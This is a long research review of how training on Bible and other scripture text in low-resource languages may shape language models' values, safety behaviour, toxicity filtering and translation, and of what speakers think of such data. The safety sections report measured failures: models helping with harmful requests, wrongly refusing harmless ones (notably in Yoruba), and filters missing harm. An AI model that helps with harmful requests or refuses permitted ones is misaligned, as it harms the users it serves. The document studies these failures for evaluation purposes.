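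However, current models are not neutral between religions. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models about converting between 14 religious and non-religious identities, in both directions. On average, the models favoured the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The amount of religious text can't easily explain this, because the Bahá'í faith surely has much less text in English than evangelical Protestantism. Models from different developers also treated the same religions differently. Later training is a plausible reason, but the models' pretraining data differ too.

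The translation of the questions can also affect the results. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an item from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire about treating the human body "like a temple", an image Paul uses in 1 Corinthians 6:19. In a language with little text besides the New Testament, a good translation of this item may closely resemble the verse, and the model may agree with it only because the words are familiar. Machine translation could make this worse, since the translation system may also have learned the language from scripture. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate for all their scenarios, although people checked samples of the output in 44 languages.

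Poor fluency is probably the most common cause of odd answers. The low score that Farid and colleagues found for Hindi is more likely to reflect misunderstanding than a distinctively Hindi morality. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that noisy training data in low-resource languages can severely impair moral reasoning, even in other languages. Rewording the questions is a simple check. Jin and colleagues asked two models each question in five phrasings, in 14 languages including Yoruba, Zulu and Uyghur. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five answers agreed.

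Noise can also look like a cultural pattern. Aksoy ran the moral foundations questionnaire 100 times per language and found higher purity scores in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. Aksoy interprets these differences as adaptation to each language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) points out that the pattern is the opposite of the expected one, because Western respondents usually rate purity low, and argues that weaker moral reasoning in some languages is a simpler explanation. Repeating a question 100 times doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a model that misunderstands it will usually do so every time.

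Poor fluency and the influence of English could together explain most of the differences that researchers have measured in today's chatbots, without any effect from scripture. But the languages they studied have plenty of other text. The case for an effect of scripture is strongest in languages with little other text, where no one has tested for it.

### A word's associations and a model's opinion

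Suppose a model trained on an early Setswana Bible gives "honouring *badimo*" a low moral rating. That Bible translates "demons" as *badimo*, the Setswana word for ancestors, so the word may have picked up bad associations from the verses around it. MoralDirection would detect these associations, but they might not show in the model's answer if it reasoned about the question first.

The model may also have learned that *badimo* means demons. In that case it has learned the wrong meaning for the word, but its values haven't changed, since someone who approves of honouring ancestors could easily disapprove of honouring demons.

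A model has stated an opinion that might come from scripture only if it understands that a question about *badimo* is about dead relatives and still says that honouring them is wrong. Researchers could distinguish such an opinion from a misunderstanding by asking the model to define the word, then asking about the same practice without using it, for example whether a family should pour out beer at a grandfather's grave. If the model no longer disapproves, the word caused the disapproval. A wrong definition can still do as much harm as a wrong opinion to a user who asks about *badimo*.

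### An experiment to separate the explanations

Swahili would be a good language for a test, because it has translations of both the Bible and the Quran as well as plenty of news. Researchers would start with a model whose pretraining data contained no Swahili, so that they could control all the Swahili it learned. They would train one copy on the Bible, one on the Quran and one on the same amount of news, and repeat each run several times with different random seeds. They would then give a duplicate of each trained copy the same chat training.

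Swahili speakers would write several hundred moral questions, each in five phrasings that avoid biblical wording. They would also translate some standard survey items and add simple comprehension questions with known answers. Before anyone saw the results, other people would record which answer each scripture supports. The most useful questions would be those for which the scriptures support different answers, such as whether drinking wine is wrong.

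| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Content of scripture | The Bible and Quran copies move towards their own book's teaching, and the news copy doesn't |
| Values carried over from English | Every copy answers much as the model does in English |
| Developers' later training | Copies that differ before chat training give similar answers after it |
| Translated questions | The copies differ on the translated items but not on those that Swahili speakers wrote |
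| Poor fluency | Answers change with the phrasing, in no consistent direction, and the copy fails the comprehension questions |

Several of these could be true at once, so the size of each effect would matter more than which was largest. Recording the direction of each change would also make the test much more sensitive to scripture's effect than just counting changed answers. If 47 of 237 answers changed at random, about half would move towards the Bible's teaching and half away from it. A split of 31 to 16 or wider would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

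## Safety behaviour in languages with mostly religious text

Safety behaviour is how a model handles requests that could lead to harm, such as those from a user who wants to hurt somebody or is thinking of suicide. A model can fail by giving harmful help, by refusing a harmless request or by misunderstanding the user. Safeguards are weaker in some low-resource languages than in English. Researchers know much less about whether religious text contributes to this, because nearly all the languages they have tested also have news, Wikipedia articles or other secular text.

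### Error rates by language

The international network of AI safety institutes published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found none since. One test covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without saying which scores belong to which model. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English, and English did worse than the others on privacy.

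Many of the failures in the smaller languages were misunderstandings. Kenyan reviewers found Swahili answers that repeated the question, switched to English or went off topic. When a user asked what to do about a hacked tax account, the model gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions. A Telugu question about whether a Japanese man was somebody's biological parent produced a barely comprehensible passage about a film star, followed by several English sentences about where Reese Witherspoon was born.

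Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested newer models in ten African languages. They wrote about 250 test scenarios for each language with the help of another model, each with two harmless and two harmful requests, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then scored a sample of the answers from 0 to 100 for safety and for quality of language. These are the scores for five of the ten models:

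| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Across the ten models, safety and language quality in the African languages correlate at 0.94. The same judge gave both scores, which may inflate the correlation, and stronger models tend to do better in general. But the weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". A test that counts only harmful answers would record these failures as safe behaviour, even though the same model might be equally unable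 to help someone asking about a fever.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives refusal rates for six low-resource languages. On average, models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.9% of harmless ones. The average for harmless requests falls to 6.5% without Yoruba, so the Yoruba rate must have been about 27%. Scripture is unlikely to explain this higher rate, since Yoruba has plenty of other text.

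Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful answers to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of wrongly refusing harmless ones among recent models. Claude Mythos 5.1 also seldom refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models did. Overall rates like these can hide failures in a language that makes up little of the test. If 1% of the test requests were in Wolof and a model failed every one, its overall score would fall by at most one percentage point.

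### Missing words for modern dangers

The Bible has no words for insulin, fentanyl or a threat to post someone's photographs online. Experiments have shown that translation models trained on scripture fail on medical sentences. In one case, an instruction about eye ointment became a sentence about punishing a woman. The same gap in vocabulary may also make a chatbot's answers less safe, but this is only conjecture.

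Some words appear in religious text, but in an unhelpful context. In the King James Version, "consent" in 1 Corinthians 7:5 refers to a husband and wife agreeing to abstain from sex for a time so that they can fast and pray. A model that learned the word mainly from this verse might associate it with marriage and prayer, and poorly answer a teenager's question about whether a partner needed to ask first.

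A model's misunderstandings can be dangerous. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. But Hausa has news and other secular text, so the model's mistakes may have had nothing to do with scripture. English training data may also contain little about the products.

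Poor fluency in a language can also make a model look safer. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) had to drop requests for copyrighted text from a test of Llama 3.1 8B. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics.

There are two reasons to doubt that vocabulary explains much of the measured gap. First, speakers of small languages often use the English, French or Spanish word for a modern drug or an app, which the model has already learned. Second, *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that models could internally represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. If this is right, a lack of words was not the main problem in those six languages, though it could still be the main problem in a language whose only training text is a New Testament.

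### OmniTOX and other filters

Developers use toxicity filters to clean training data and check model output. Meta built OmniTOX to check the output of Omnilingual MT, its translation system for about 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues define toxicity as profanity or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse. An encoder called OmniSONAR turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning in roughly the same way in any language. A small neural network then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the sentence is toxic. The team trained only the neural network, using 60,194 labelled sentences in 30 languages. About 40% of these sentences were in English or Spanish, and each of the other languages had no more than about 1,500.

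OmniTOX averaged a ROC AUC of 0.86 across the 30 languages, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor, MuTox. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen toxic sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. OmniTOX's results ranged from 0.664 to 0.972, and in the worst language it would rank about one such pair in three the wrong way round. A version trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82, so much of the ability carries over to languages with no labelled examples.

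Nobody has tested OmniTOX in the remaining 1,570 or so languages, which must include nearly all of those whose text is mostly scripture. Alastruey and colleagues warn that the encoder may represent languages with little training data poorly and that the detector may favour Western ideas of what is toxic. The encoder presumably learned many of these languages largely from the Bible, so it might fail to capture the meaning of modern insults. This is a conjecture, but it could be tested with a hundred insults and a hundred harmless sentences, which a few speakers could write in an afternoon.

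Filters may also misjudge violence in scripture, though this is conjecture. In the King James Version, Samson boasts of killing a thousand men "with the jaw of an ass". A filter based on a list of rude words might flag the word "ass", and one based on meaning might flag the killing. If a developer cleaned web pages with such a filter, a low-resource language could lose part of the only text it has.

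Meta's team also used OmniTOX to look for toxicity that translation adds. They subtracted each language's average score for ordinary harmless sentences, because the detector scores some languages higher than others across the board:

added toxicity = (translation's score − average for its language) − (source's score − average for its language)

Suppose harmless sentences average −4 in English and −2 in another language. If a harmless English sentence scores −4 and its translation scores −2, the added toxicity is zero because each score matches the average for its language. For languages without such averages, the team used raw scores, so this two-point difference would count as added toxicity.

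In a test on 207 languages, OmniTOX flagged 0.52% of one Omnilingual MT model's translations into English and 0.06% of its translations out of English. Much of the model's translated training text is scripture, so this is mild evidence that scripture data doesn't make a translator abusive. The evidence is limited because the test sentences were harmless and unlikely to prompt abusive translations. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* mentions "potentially toxic results" as a reason for leaving out religious text, but its concern also includes the cultural harm of missionary texts, which OmniTOX doesn't measure. Hutchinson asks whether errors by a translator trained on sacred texts could spread hate speech or misinformation about religion, and nobody seems to have tested this.

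Filters that check whole conversations do worse in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such filters could tell if a conversation broke a given safety policy. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard filter's F1 score fell from 97% in English to 78% when the policy and conversation were both in one of ten African languages. The larger version's score fell from 95% to 52%. Azime and colleagues found that some filters mostly missed harm in African languages while others mostly flagged harmless requests, so the errors have no common direction that scripture could explain.

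Abdullahi and colleagues had planned to include an eleventh language, Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. They dropped it because Google's translations scored an average of only 0.38 out of 100 for the conversations and zero for the policies. Benchmarks that rely on machine translation will tend to leave out the languages with the least text, which are also the most likely to depend on scripture for training data.

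### Religious answers to people in distress

Someone who tells a chatbot in Guarani that they can't go on might receive an answer that sounds like a psalm. This is a conjecture, since researchers have found scripture wording in translations but no published test seems to have looked for it in replies to people in distress.

A religious phrase in such a reply wouldn't show that training on scripture caused it. Models rarely mention religion in everyday ethical advice, but *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* found that they mention it more often when the subject is grief and loss.

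Religious comfort can be appropriate, since many speakers of these languages are Christians who might welcome it. It becomes dangerous if the model offers it instead of asking whether the person is safe and where they can get help, or if the model tells a sick person that illness is a punishment for sin. A test would have to score practical help and religious wording separately.

Existing measurements are too crude to show how mostly religious training text affects a model's safety behaviour. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused 47.3% of Kazakh prompts about self-harm and 50.5% of those about health. The paper counted refusals by keyword search and included replies that directed the user to support services, so a kind and useful answer to a suicidal person could count the same as a flat "no".

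### Too little text and too little safety training

The main rival explanation is that models have too little text of any kind, and too little safety training, in these languages. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the main causes of weak safety behaviour include uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of safety examples in the languages themselves. They do not list the kind of text as a cause, but this may only be because nobody has studied it.

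Languages with plenty of secular text have safety gaps too. Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Hindi had the same rate as Yoruba despite having far more text. The numbers are small, and software did both the translating and the judging. But in the safety institutes' weakest category, Japanese and Korean, like Swahili, fell to about 50% acceptable answers for at least one model. Neither Japanese nor Korean depends on scripture or lacks text, so the likelier cause there is that safety training was done in other languages.

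The differences between models support the same conclusion. In the AfriGuard results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 points lower on safety in African languages than in English, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 2 points lower. Both developers had access to much the same public text in Twi or Wolof. OpenAI may also have collected private data, but its model's size and later training probably account for much of the difference.

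Azime and colleagues also trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on requests in African languages paired with suitable answers. Its F1 score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, and it gave more proper refusals and fewer garbled replies. The improvement seems to support both the explanation that safety training is scarce and the vocabulary explanation, because the examples also gave the model modern sentences on subjects that scripture leaves out.

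Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its existing safety behaviour, even when the new text is harmless. A chatbot fine-tuned on a New Testament might become less safe for this reason, but harmless secular text could have the same effect. *BYOL* (2026) reports that merging a model adapted to Chichewa or Māori with another model helped to preserve its English-like behaviour on toxicity and bias, but that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety.

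The shortage of text and of safety training can explain most of what researchers have measured so far, but in a language whose only available text is a Bible, the kind of text could also affect safety behaviour.

### Holding the amount of text fixed

No published safety study appears to have kept the amount of text the same while changing its domain. The Swahili experiment proposed for testing values could do this if researchers also varied the amount. They would train one copy of a model on the whole Bible and another on a random half of its chapters. Two more copies would learn from the same numbers of words of news. All four would then get identical safety training in English. If H is the percentage of harmful requests that a copy helps with, then:

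effect of domain = ½ × [(H(Bible, half) − H(news, half)) + (H(Bible, whole) − H(news, whole))]

effect of amount = ½ × [(H(Bible, half) − H(Bible, whole)) + (H(news, half) − H(news, whole))]

For example, suppose the copies trained on the Bible helped with 12% of harmful requests after half the text and 10% after all of it, while the copies trained on news helped with 8% and 6%. The domain effect (Bible versus news) would be 4 percentage points, and the amount effect (half versus all of the text) would be 2. Repeating the experiment with some safety training in Swahili would show how much that training lowers these rates, and whether it lowers them more for the Bible copies.

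Each copy would need to be tested on about 430 harmful requests for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 10% and 5%. Gaikwad's 75 requests would be far too few, but AfriGuard already has 982 Swahili test requests, about half of them harmful. The harmless half could be used to measure wrongful refusals. Swahili speakers would need to mark misunderstandings separately, because a copy that understood nothing would otherwise appear to be the safest.

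Sorting the requests by subject before the test would be most informative. Scripture has many words for murder, theft and drunkenness but none for online abuse or modern drugs. If missing words are the cause, the Bible copies should do worse than the news copies on the modern subjects and about as well on the old ones. If the cause is something else about scripture, such as its style, they should do worse on both.

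## What speakers say about scripture data, and what can replace it

Researchers have seldom asked speakers of low-resource languages what they think of models that learn from scripture. Two surveys and one set of interviews come closest. Most speakers who took part wanted translation software in their own languages, and they worried about both religion and who would control the data.

### Two surveys in Latin America

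In *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples such as the Maya, Nahua, Zapotec, Quechua and Aymara. They recruited participants online, partly through personal contacts. All but one participant answered the 12-question form in Spanish. The researchers then interviewed two participants at greater length.

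A strong majority of respondents thought machine translation would benefit their language. Everyday conversation was the most popular subject for it, with 15 votes, followed by science and education, culture and traditions, and medicine and health, with 14 each. A New Testament is poor training material for most of these subjects. Seventeen of the 22 respondents said their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders.

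On the form, most participants couldn't think of a topic that a machine should not translate because it might do harm. Religion was the next most common answer. Some wanted to keep ceremonies and healers' songs away from outsiders, while others feared the influence of Western religion. Only the fear of Western religion counts against scripture data. Someone who wants to keep ceremonies private would probably prefer a model trained on the Bible to one trained on recordings of ceremonies.

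Mager and colleagues advise researchers to consult a community before using its Bible, and to avoid the Bible altogether where they have no close relationship with the community, as in experiments on very many languages. They base this advice on the history of missionary translation as well as a few comments from 22 people, which alone would be thin support for ruling out most large multilingual models. In one of their examples, Christians in Zoquipan, the first author's community in the Mexican state of Nayarit, used a Bible translated by SIL, and this set off a conflict within the community. The paper mentions the conflict only in one sentence of a footnote, so it isn't clear what people fought over or whether the wording of the translation mattered. Mager and colleagues add in the same footnote that many communities were already Christian when they received a translation.

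Participants also worried about bad translations. They split almost evenly over whether researchers should publish an experimental system, and one objected that learners "would learn in the wrong way". Another wanted community members involved so that "some words that do not exist are not imposed". Missionaries have long coined words for these languages, and a model trained on their translations would reproduce those words.

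The master's thesis on Yucatec Maya, *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible*, included a larger survey of 84 speakers, who also broadly supported machine translation. They were concerned about data sovereignty (a community's right to control the data its members produce), colonial training data, and outsiders extracting Maya knowledge for their own benefit. The thesis concludes that developers should prioritize text produced by the community over the Bible, even when data is scarce.

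The survey supports this conclusion fairly well on the question of control, but it is less clear how many Maya speakers would object to the Bible itself. "Colonial" data could also include the petitions and land records in the Yucatec archive, and Hanks found that Maya Christians had come to treat the missionaries' prayers as their own. The sample of 84 is also small. Even if it had been random, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

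### Interviews with researchers in Australia

*It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 researchers who had worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, so the study is mainly evidence of what experienced researchers think. The interviewees weren't asked about scripture data.

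All 17 said a project "must start with a community need". Most said the communities they worked with wanted technology chiefly to pass on their culture. Some recommended work on Australian Kriol, Torres Strait Creole and Aboriginal English, which many people use to deal with schools and health services. Several wanted better tools for searching old recordings. A developer who starts from the available text is unlikely to think of any of these projects, because someone with a parallel Bible will mostly think of building a translator.

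Missions in Australia have a mixed record on language. Cooper and colleagues note that until the mid-twentieth century, the government forbade Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people from speaking their own languages in government and mission schools. A speaker's opinion of a mission's Bible translation may therefore depend on what that mission did in its classrooms.

### Christian speakers and others the studies missed

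Nobody seems to have surveyed Christian speakers of a small language about whether they mind a model being trained on their Bible. Mager and colleagues did not ask about religion on their form, so we can't tell from their results whether Christians objected less than others.

The evidence on Christian speakers is indirect. Hutchinson acknowledges that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep a threatened language alive. The Anindilyakwa people of Groote Eylandt, in northern Australia, reinterpreted the missions' Christianity. Speakers of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, apply their own customs about the dead to recorded Bible readings if the reader has died. So people can value a translation and still want a say in how others use it. Lakota translators made their own Bible, but we can't infer from that whether they would welcome a Lakota chatbot or object strongly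 to one.

We also learn little from these studies about people who are rarely online, who don't read Spanish, or who have no particular interest in language activism. About a quarter of the translations in the eBible corpus are in languages spoken mainly in Papua New Guinea, but none of the three studies covered Papua New Guinea, Africa or Asia. Mager and colleagues themselves warn that wariness of outside researchers varies greatly between regions.

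### Whether developers may reuse a sacred text

Hutchinson wants researchers to justify using scripture data but doesn't call for a ban. Researchers could argue that the field's norms now allow it because the field has used Bibles for so long. Hutchinson replies that this argument would be stronger if the field were more culturally diverse and examined itself more often.

Hutchinson also considers a test from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people judge a practice without knowing their own position in society. Here, researchers would judge the use of sacred texts without knowing which religion was theirs, or whether missionaries had nearly wiped it out. Hutchinson finds this attractive but doubts that anyone can set their own background aside. In practice, Hutchinson recommends that researchers state their relationship to the religion and talk to its members. Hutchinson's own statement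 describes a secular setting, no training in religious studies and competence only in English.

The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, whom Hutchinson cites, takes a harsher view. He argues that the result of Christian and Islamic efforts to convert Indigenous peoples amounts to cultural genocide. He thinks freedom of religion can't make this a fair contest, because missions sometimes made schooling and health care conditional on conversion. Hutchinson thinks the charge is valid in some cases but may be too strong where people blended Christianity with their own traditions. If Hutchinson is right, a developer would need to know the history of each translation, which is reasonable for one language but a very large job for a model that covers 1,600.

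Meta took a narrower approach for the speech models it trained on New Testament readings. It consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not regard the New Testament as too sacred for machine learning. It added that this isn't true of every religion's texts, and gave the Quran as an example. The conclusion about Christians is believable, but Indigenous critics object to the Bible's role in converting and controlling their communities, which is mostly a separate issue from whether the text is too sacred to use. Christian ethicists have no special authority to excuse that role.

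### IBM's containment process

Domingues and colleagues, the IBM researchers who ran the Guarani Mbya experiments, object much more strongly to scripture data. They call the Bible "culturally toxic" training data, meaning that in an Indigenous setting it may lead a model to produce undesirable or offensive text. They quote a Dakota author who describes the Bible as "a tool for the colonization process", but also acknowledge that it is sacred to some Indigenous people. They base the label on history and on Indigenous writers rather than on a survey of Guarani Mbya speakers, and a Christian speaker could find the label itself offensive.

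*Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* sets out the team's four rules for containing such data. Everyone who handles the data has to know the risks. The team does not publish the data or the models, even for other AI researchers. It tests and deploys prototypes only with the community's express permission. It also tells the community what data and models exist and what is wrong with them, and sets rules for using them.

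Most of the Bible text came from eBible's public website, so these rules could not keep the verses private. They could stop a model trained on the verses from spreading, which probably matters more. But other researchers can check the results only by asking for access under strict conditions.

Domingues and colleagues applied this policy to their best translator, which had possible traces of scripture in 4.7% of its test outputs. They would let a community that urgently needed a translator use this one, but only among members who understood the risks and with someone monitoring the output. For the general public, they recommend a translator trained without the Bible, even though it is less accurate. They expect a filter for biblical words to catch the obvious cases but not all of them. They say the community should make the final decision.

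A Guarani Mbya community did make such a decision, though not about the Bible. In 2023 the Tenondé Porã community, on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited the researchers to its high school. Over 14 workshops, students tried out a writing assistant whose translator had been fine-tuned without scripture. Some of them already used Guarani Mbya as a code to talk privately in a video game's public forums. After four months, the community became concerned about exposing its language and culture to the internet, which leaving out the Bible did not address. It asked the team to suspend the project while it deliberated. The researchers stopped and assured the community that they had collected no language data.

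A later paper from IBM and a Brazilian university, *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, left out all religious text, and its ethical statement says that everyone whose work went into the dataset had consented. After fine-tuning on 3,319 sentence pairs, the Guarani Mbya translator scored 40 on chrF when translating into Portuguese. The Nheengatu translator scored 67 with 6,699 pairs and 41 with only 500. A few hundred sentences may therefore be enough in one language to reach a score that takes a few thousand in another, although in both cases the test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences.

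These translation models still drew on missionary linguistics, even though scripture was left out. Most of the Guarani Mbya sentences came from a dictionary hosted in SIL's online archive. Both models also started from Meta's NLLB, whose makers had used Bible text. A developer who wants to avoid missionary work entirely would have to give up resources like these as well as the Bible.

### JW300 and the right to refuse

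The clearest refusal on record came from a publisher. The Jehovah's Witnesses declined to let Masakhane, the African research network, use JW300, the corpus on which the network had been training translation models. By March 2024, according to Hutchinson, other works had cited JW300 more than 180 times. Models already trained on a corpus keep what they learned from it even after a public library removes it.

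Masakhane is about as speaker-led as large-scale language technology projects get, yet a religious organisation based in the United States could decide whether the project could use these texts in African languages. That decision legally belonged to the copyright owner, who didn't have to ask the speakers before either granting or refusing permission. Similarly, a generous licence on a Bible shows that the publisher agrees to its use, but not that the community does.

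Speakers don't agree on who should own language data either. In the survey by Mager and colleagues, 29.4% of answers favoured the community, 20.6% the speakers who took part in the research, and 17% the outside research group. There was a strong feeling that data should be publicly available, and one participant complained that academics and libraries held recordings that the public could not use. Some suggested Creative Commons licences. Mager and colleagues reply that these weren't designed for Indigenous communities and so might not suit them, and that commercial use calls for a separate agreement about money.

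If a community puts its stories online under an open licence so that its own members can use them, companies can generally use them too, which leaves the community with less control. A partial solution, which Mager and colleagues describe as promising, is a set of labels that a community can attach to its material to state what it permits. But the labels will have no effect on a program that collects millions of web pages unless it is built to look for them.

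### Commissioned translations

Developers can avoid both scripture and most copyright problems by paying people to translate new text. Google did this for *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset with translations into 115 languages. It averages about 52,000 words per language, roughly a fifteenth the length of a Bible, so the choice of sentences mattered a great deal.

One part of SMOL consists of 863 English sentences translated into 81 languages, chosen to cover as many common words as possible in as few sentences as possible. A program scored each candidate sentence by the share of its words that were on a target list, picked the best, removed its words from the list and repeated the process. In a trial on nine languages with plenty of text, which stood in for low-resource ones, this method scored 31.7 on chrF, against 30.5 for sentences chosen at random. But on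 real web text the program tended to pick nonsense strings packed with nouns, verbs and other content words, so a researcher had to read and edit the candidates. The final sentences contain 5,519 different words.

The other part has 584 short documents in 100 languages, though languages with fewer speakers have as few as 66 of them. A language model wrote them in English from prompts that varied the topic, tense and level of formality. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on both parts and an earlier word list raised its chrF scores for translation from English by about 4 points. Caswell and colleagues did not train a comparison model on scripture, so their results don't show how many Bible verses this text could replace.

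Commissioned text is biased too. All of SMOL was translated from English, so it may contain unnatural translations and leave out subjects that matter locally, both common complaints about Bible translations. Google's team checked for copied Google Translate output, odd sentence lengths and the wrong language, but it had no independent way to check fluency in all the languages. Caswell and colleagues say the data would benefit from a thorough review by community members other than the translators.

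Training in the other direction, into English, failed because the model overfitted. Each English sentence was repeated in the training data with translations in up to 115 languages. The same kind of repetition made the translator for 39 Indigenous languages return whole Bible verses. Any text translated into many languages, sacred or not, can cause this problem.

Meta's equivalent is MeDLEy, the set of about 2,200 sentences that it had people translate into 109 languages. Alastruey and colleagues explain that good translators are hard to find because young people who have moved to the cities often know English but are less fluent in the low-resource language. Their grandparents speak it fluently, but their second language is usually the country's official one. So Meta also had translators work from other languages, such as Spanish for the Central American languages Mískito and K'iche'.

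Ordinary conversation is hard to translate without context. The English "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, or how politely, and many languages require the translator to choose. A Bible translator can get this information from the surrounding chapter, but someone translating isolated sentences has to guess. Meta's team therefore put every sentence in a paragraph and told translators who was involved, where such a text might appear and what tone it should have.

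### Dictionaries, news and recorded speech

Dictionaries are the most widely available alternative. Alastruey and colleagues list a collection of dictionaries that covers about 1,000 languages. Most of its entries are single words or short phrases, which help with missing vocabulary but not with grammar or tone. Printed dictionaries that contain example sentences are more useful. In earlier experiments, a few hundred such sentences could improve everyday translation considerably.

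Alternatives to scripture data need careful preparation. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* reports that the IBM team removed about 6% of its Nheengatu sentence pairs and corrected errors in about another 10%. The translator's average BLEU score rose from 18.9 to 38.6, and the share of output good enough to use without correction rose from 18% to about 48%. Some of this improvement must come from changes to the test, since the team also corrected errors in the test sentences. But the cleaning was clearly worthwhile, and it depended more on people who could spend days on it than on expensive computers.

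News covers modern life and is mostly well edited. The African news collection described earlier covered 21 languages, but professional translators had to produce much of it, and many smaller languages have no newspaper. Government documents could partly fill this gap. They are stiff, but they have words for elections and hospitals. Mager and colleagues argue that countries such as Mexico and Bolivia, which recognise Indigenous languages in their constitutions, are obliged to translate their laws and official pages into them, but haven't done so. In Brazil, a team has translated the constitution into Nheengatu.

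Recorded speech would be the best remedy for a solemn register, because it contains the jokes, interruptions and half-finished sentences that Bibles lack. When researchers added transcribed conversation and more dictionary and school text to the training data of a Nheengatu translator, its scores on conversation rose steeply. However, someone has to transcribe the recordings, and old ones are often in archives that speakers can't easily reach. People who told a linguist a story in 1985 did not agree to have it used to train a chatbot. Families may also object to the use of a dead relative's voice in a product.

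Private messages would be even closer to everyday language. According to Mager and colleagues, speakers of Wixárika and Quechua write to each other on WhatsApp and make memes on Facebook. So everyday text exists in at least some of these languages, but much of it is private, and some speakers value their language partly because outsiders can't read it.

### Data that speakers control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is the best-known example of a community organisation that controls its own language data. It publishes the Kaitiakitanga licence, which *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* cites as one attempt at a new kind of agreement. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship: the organisation that holds the data looks after it for the people it came from, instead of owning it outright, and decides who may use it. This lets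 speakers refuse access to their data, which they could not do with JW300. But this arrangement needs an organisation with enough money and technical skill to run it, and most communities whose largest text is a New Testament don't have one.

Speakers are also making data in many other places. Caswell and colleagues list projects for Oshiwambo, Emakhuwa, Inuktitut and four Indigenous languages of Peru, among others. They consider the results especially good because researchers fluent in the languages usually produce them. GhanaNLP, a group working on West African languages, has a public translation app. Together these projects cover dozens of languages, but each has its own format and licence, so a developer can't collect their data as easily as verses that already share a numbering system.

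The IBM researchers have proposed a way to start with very little data. They would build a rough first model from dictionaries, grammars and theses, with the community's approval, and let people use it for things they want to write. Whatever they wrote would belong to the community, and the developers could train on it only with permission. Over time, community members would learn to run the model themselves. The team admits it still has to show this works. At Tenondé Porã, the community suspended the project before it got that far.

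This kind of work resembles missionary practice in its long commitment to a community. Cooper and colleagues recommend long relationships and data that remains usable after a project ends, and Dobrin and Good admired missionaries for staying with a community for many years. But speakers documenting their own language choose the texts themselves, so they can record a recipe or a quarrel over a fence, whereas a mission would normally start with the Gospel of Mark. These speakers lack a base of donors willing to pay for twenty years of work on a single language.

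Some of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed suggested building a tool with one community and then letting others adapt it. That would make the software cheaper for each new language, but someone would still have to gather that language's words and recordings.

| Source | Languages covered | Main expense | Main weakness | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible translations | About 1,600 in Meta's training data | Already paid for | Few subjects, often old or formal | Bible societies and missions |
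| Dictionaries | About 1,000 | Scanning and cleaning | Few full sentences | Authors and publishers |
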